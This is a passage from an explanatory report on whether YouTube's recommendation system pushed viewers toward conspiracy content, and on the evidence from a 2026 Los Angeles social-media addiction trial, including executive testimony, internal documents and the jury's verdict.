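All of these experiments tested a different system from the one Chaslot worked on. By 2020 YouTube had replaced the models from his time there, added satisfaction signals and begun to filter out borderline videos. The available videos and the audience changed too. Brown told The Markup that even her own study might produce different results if repeated two years later.

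A finding of few rabbit holes in 2020 could therefore mean that the system never produced many, or that it did until YouTube intervened. Conspiracy recommendations fell during 2019, which favours the second explanation for conspiracy videos, but the evidence goes back only to October 2018, when Faddoul and colleagues began collecting data.

Chaslot's data has the same limit. He began tracking recommendations in 2016, three years after he left, so AlgoTransparency cannot show what the system was doing when he complained about it. YouTube's own logs and test results from those years could show this, if the company kept them.

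### Evidence from the Los Angeles trial

Some internal evidence came out in 2026, when a 20-year-old Californian known as Kaley G.M. took YouTube and Meta to court in Los Angeles, saying she had become addicted to social media as a child. She started using YouTube at six, which would have been in about 2011 or 2012.

Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned Goodrow about the billion-hour target, which YouTube had called a "big, hairy, audacious goal," and showed him company documents indicating that engagement was a priority. Goodrow answered that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" but to give people the most value, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). He said YouTube did not want anybody to be addicted and had introduced timers and reminders to take breaks.

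Goodrow was describing the present, and his answer is the company's clearest recent statement of its goal. It fits his argument since 2011 that watch time was a way of estimating value. But the software of Chaslot's day could only count minutes and had no way to observe value.

It is unclear how long Chaslot worked under that target. *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026) dates the target to 2013, the year he left, while Shortform gives 2012.

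The other documents bear less directly on his account. Fortune (2026) reported that Lanier, in his opening statement, showed jurors internal Google papers that likened some of the company's products to a casino. Tech Oversight Project's *YouTube Addiction Inc* (2026) says that strategy documents described driving daily usage as incompatible with digital wellbeing, but this is the campaign group's paraphrase, and the group chose the exhibits to make a case. Creator Handbook describes unsealed messages in which employees discussed "viewer addiction." A YouTube executive accepted that the messages were genuine but said they concerned a separate app for making videos.

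The jury found that negligence by YouTube and Meta had been a substantial factor in harming Kaley. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended $3 million more as punishment. YouTube's lawyer had pointed to her sworn testimony that she was not addicted to the site. The jurors did not need to decide whether recommendations had favoured conspiracy videos. Patton (2026) reported in *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* that YouTube reached a confidential settlement in another Los Angeles case in June, a month before trial. YouTube appealed against the Kaley verdict in July, and Fortune (2026) reported that its lawyers would set out their arguments in later filings.
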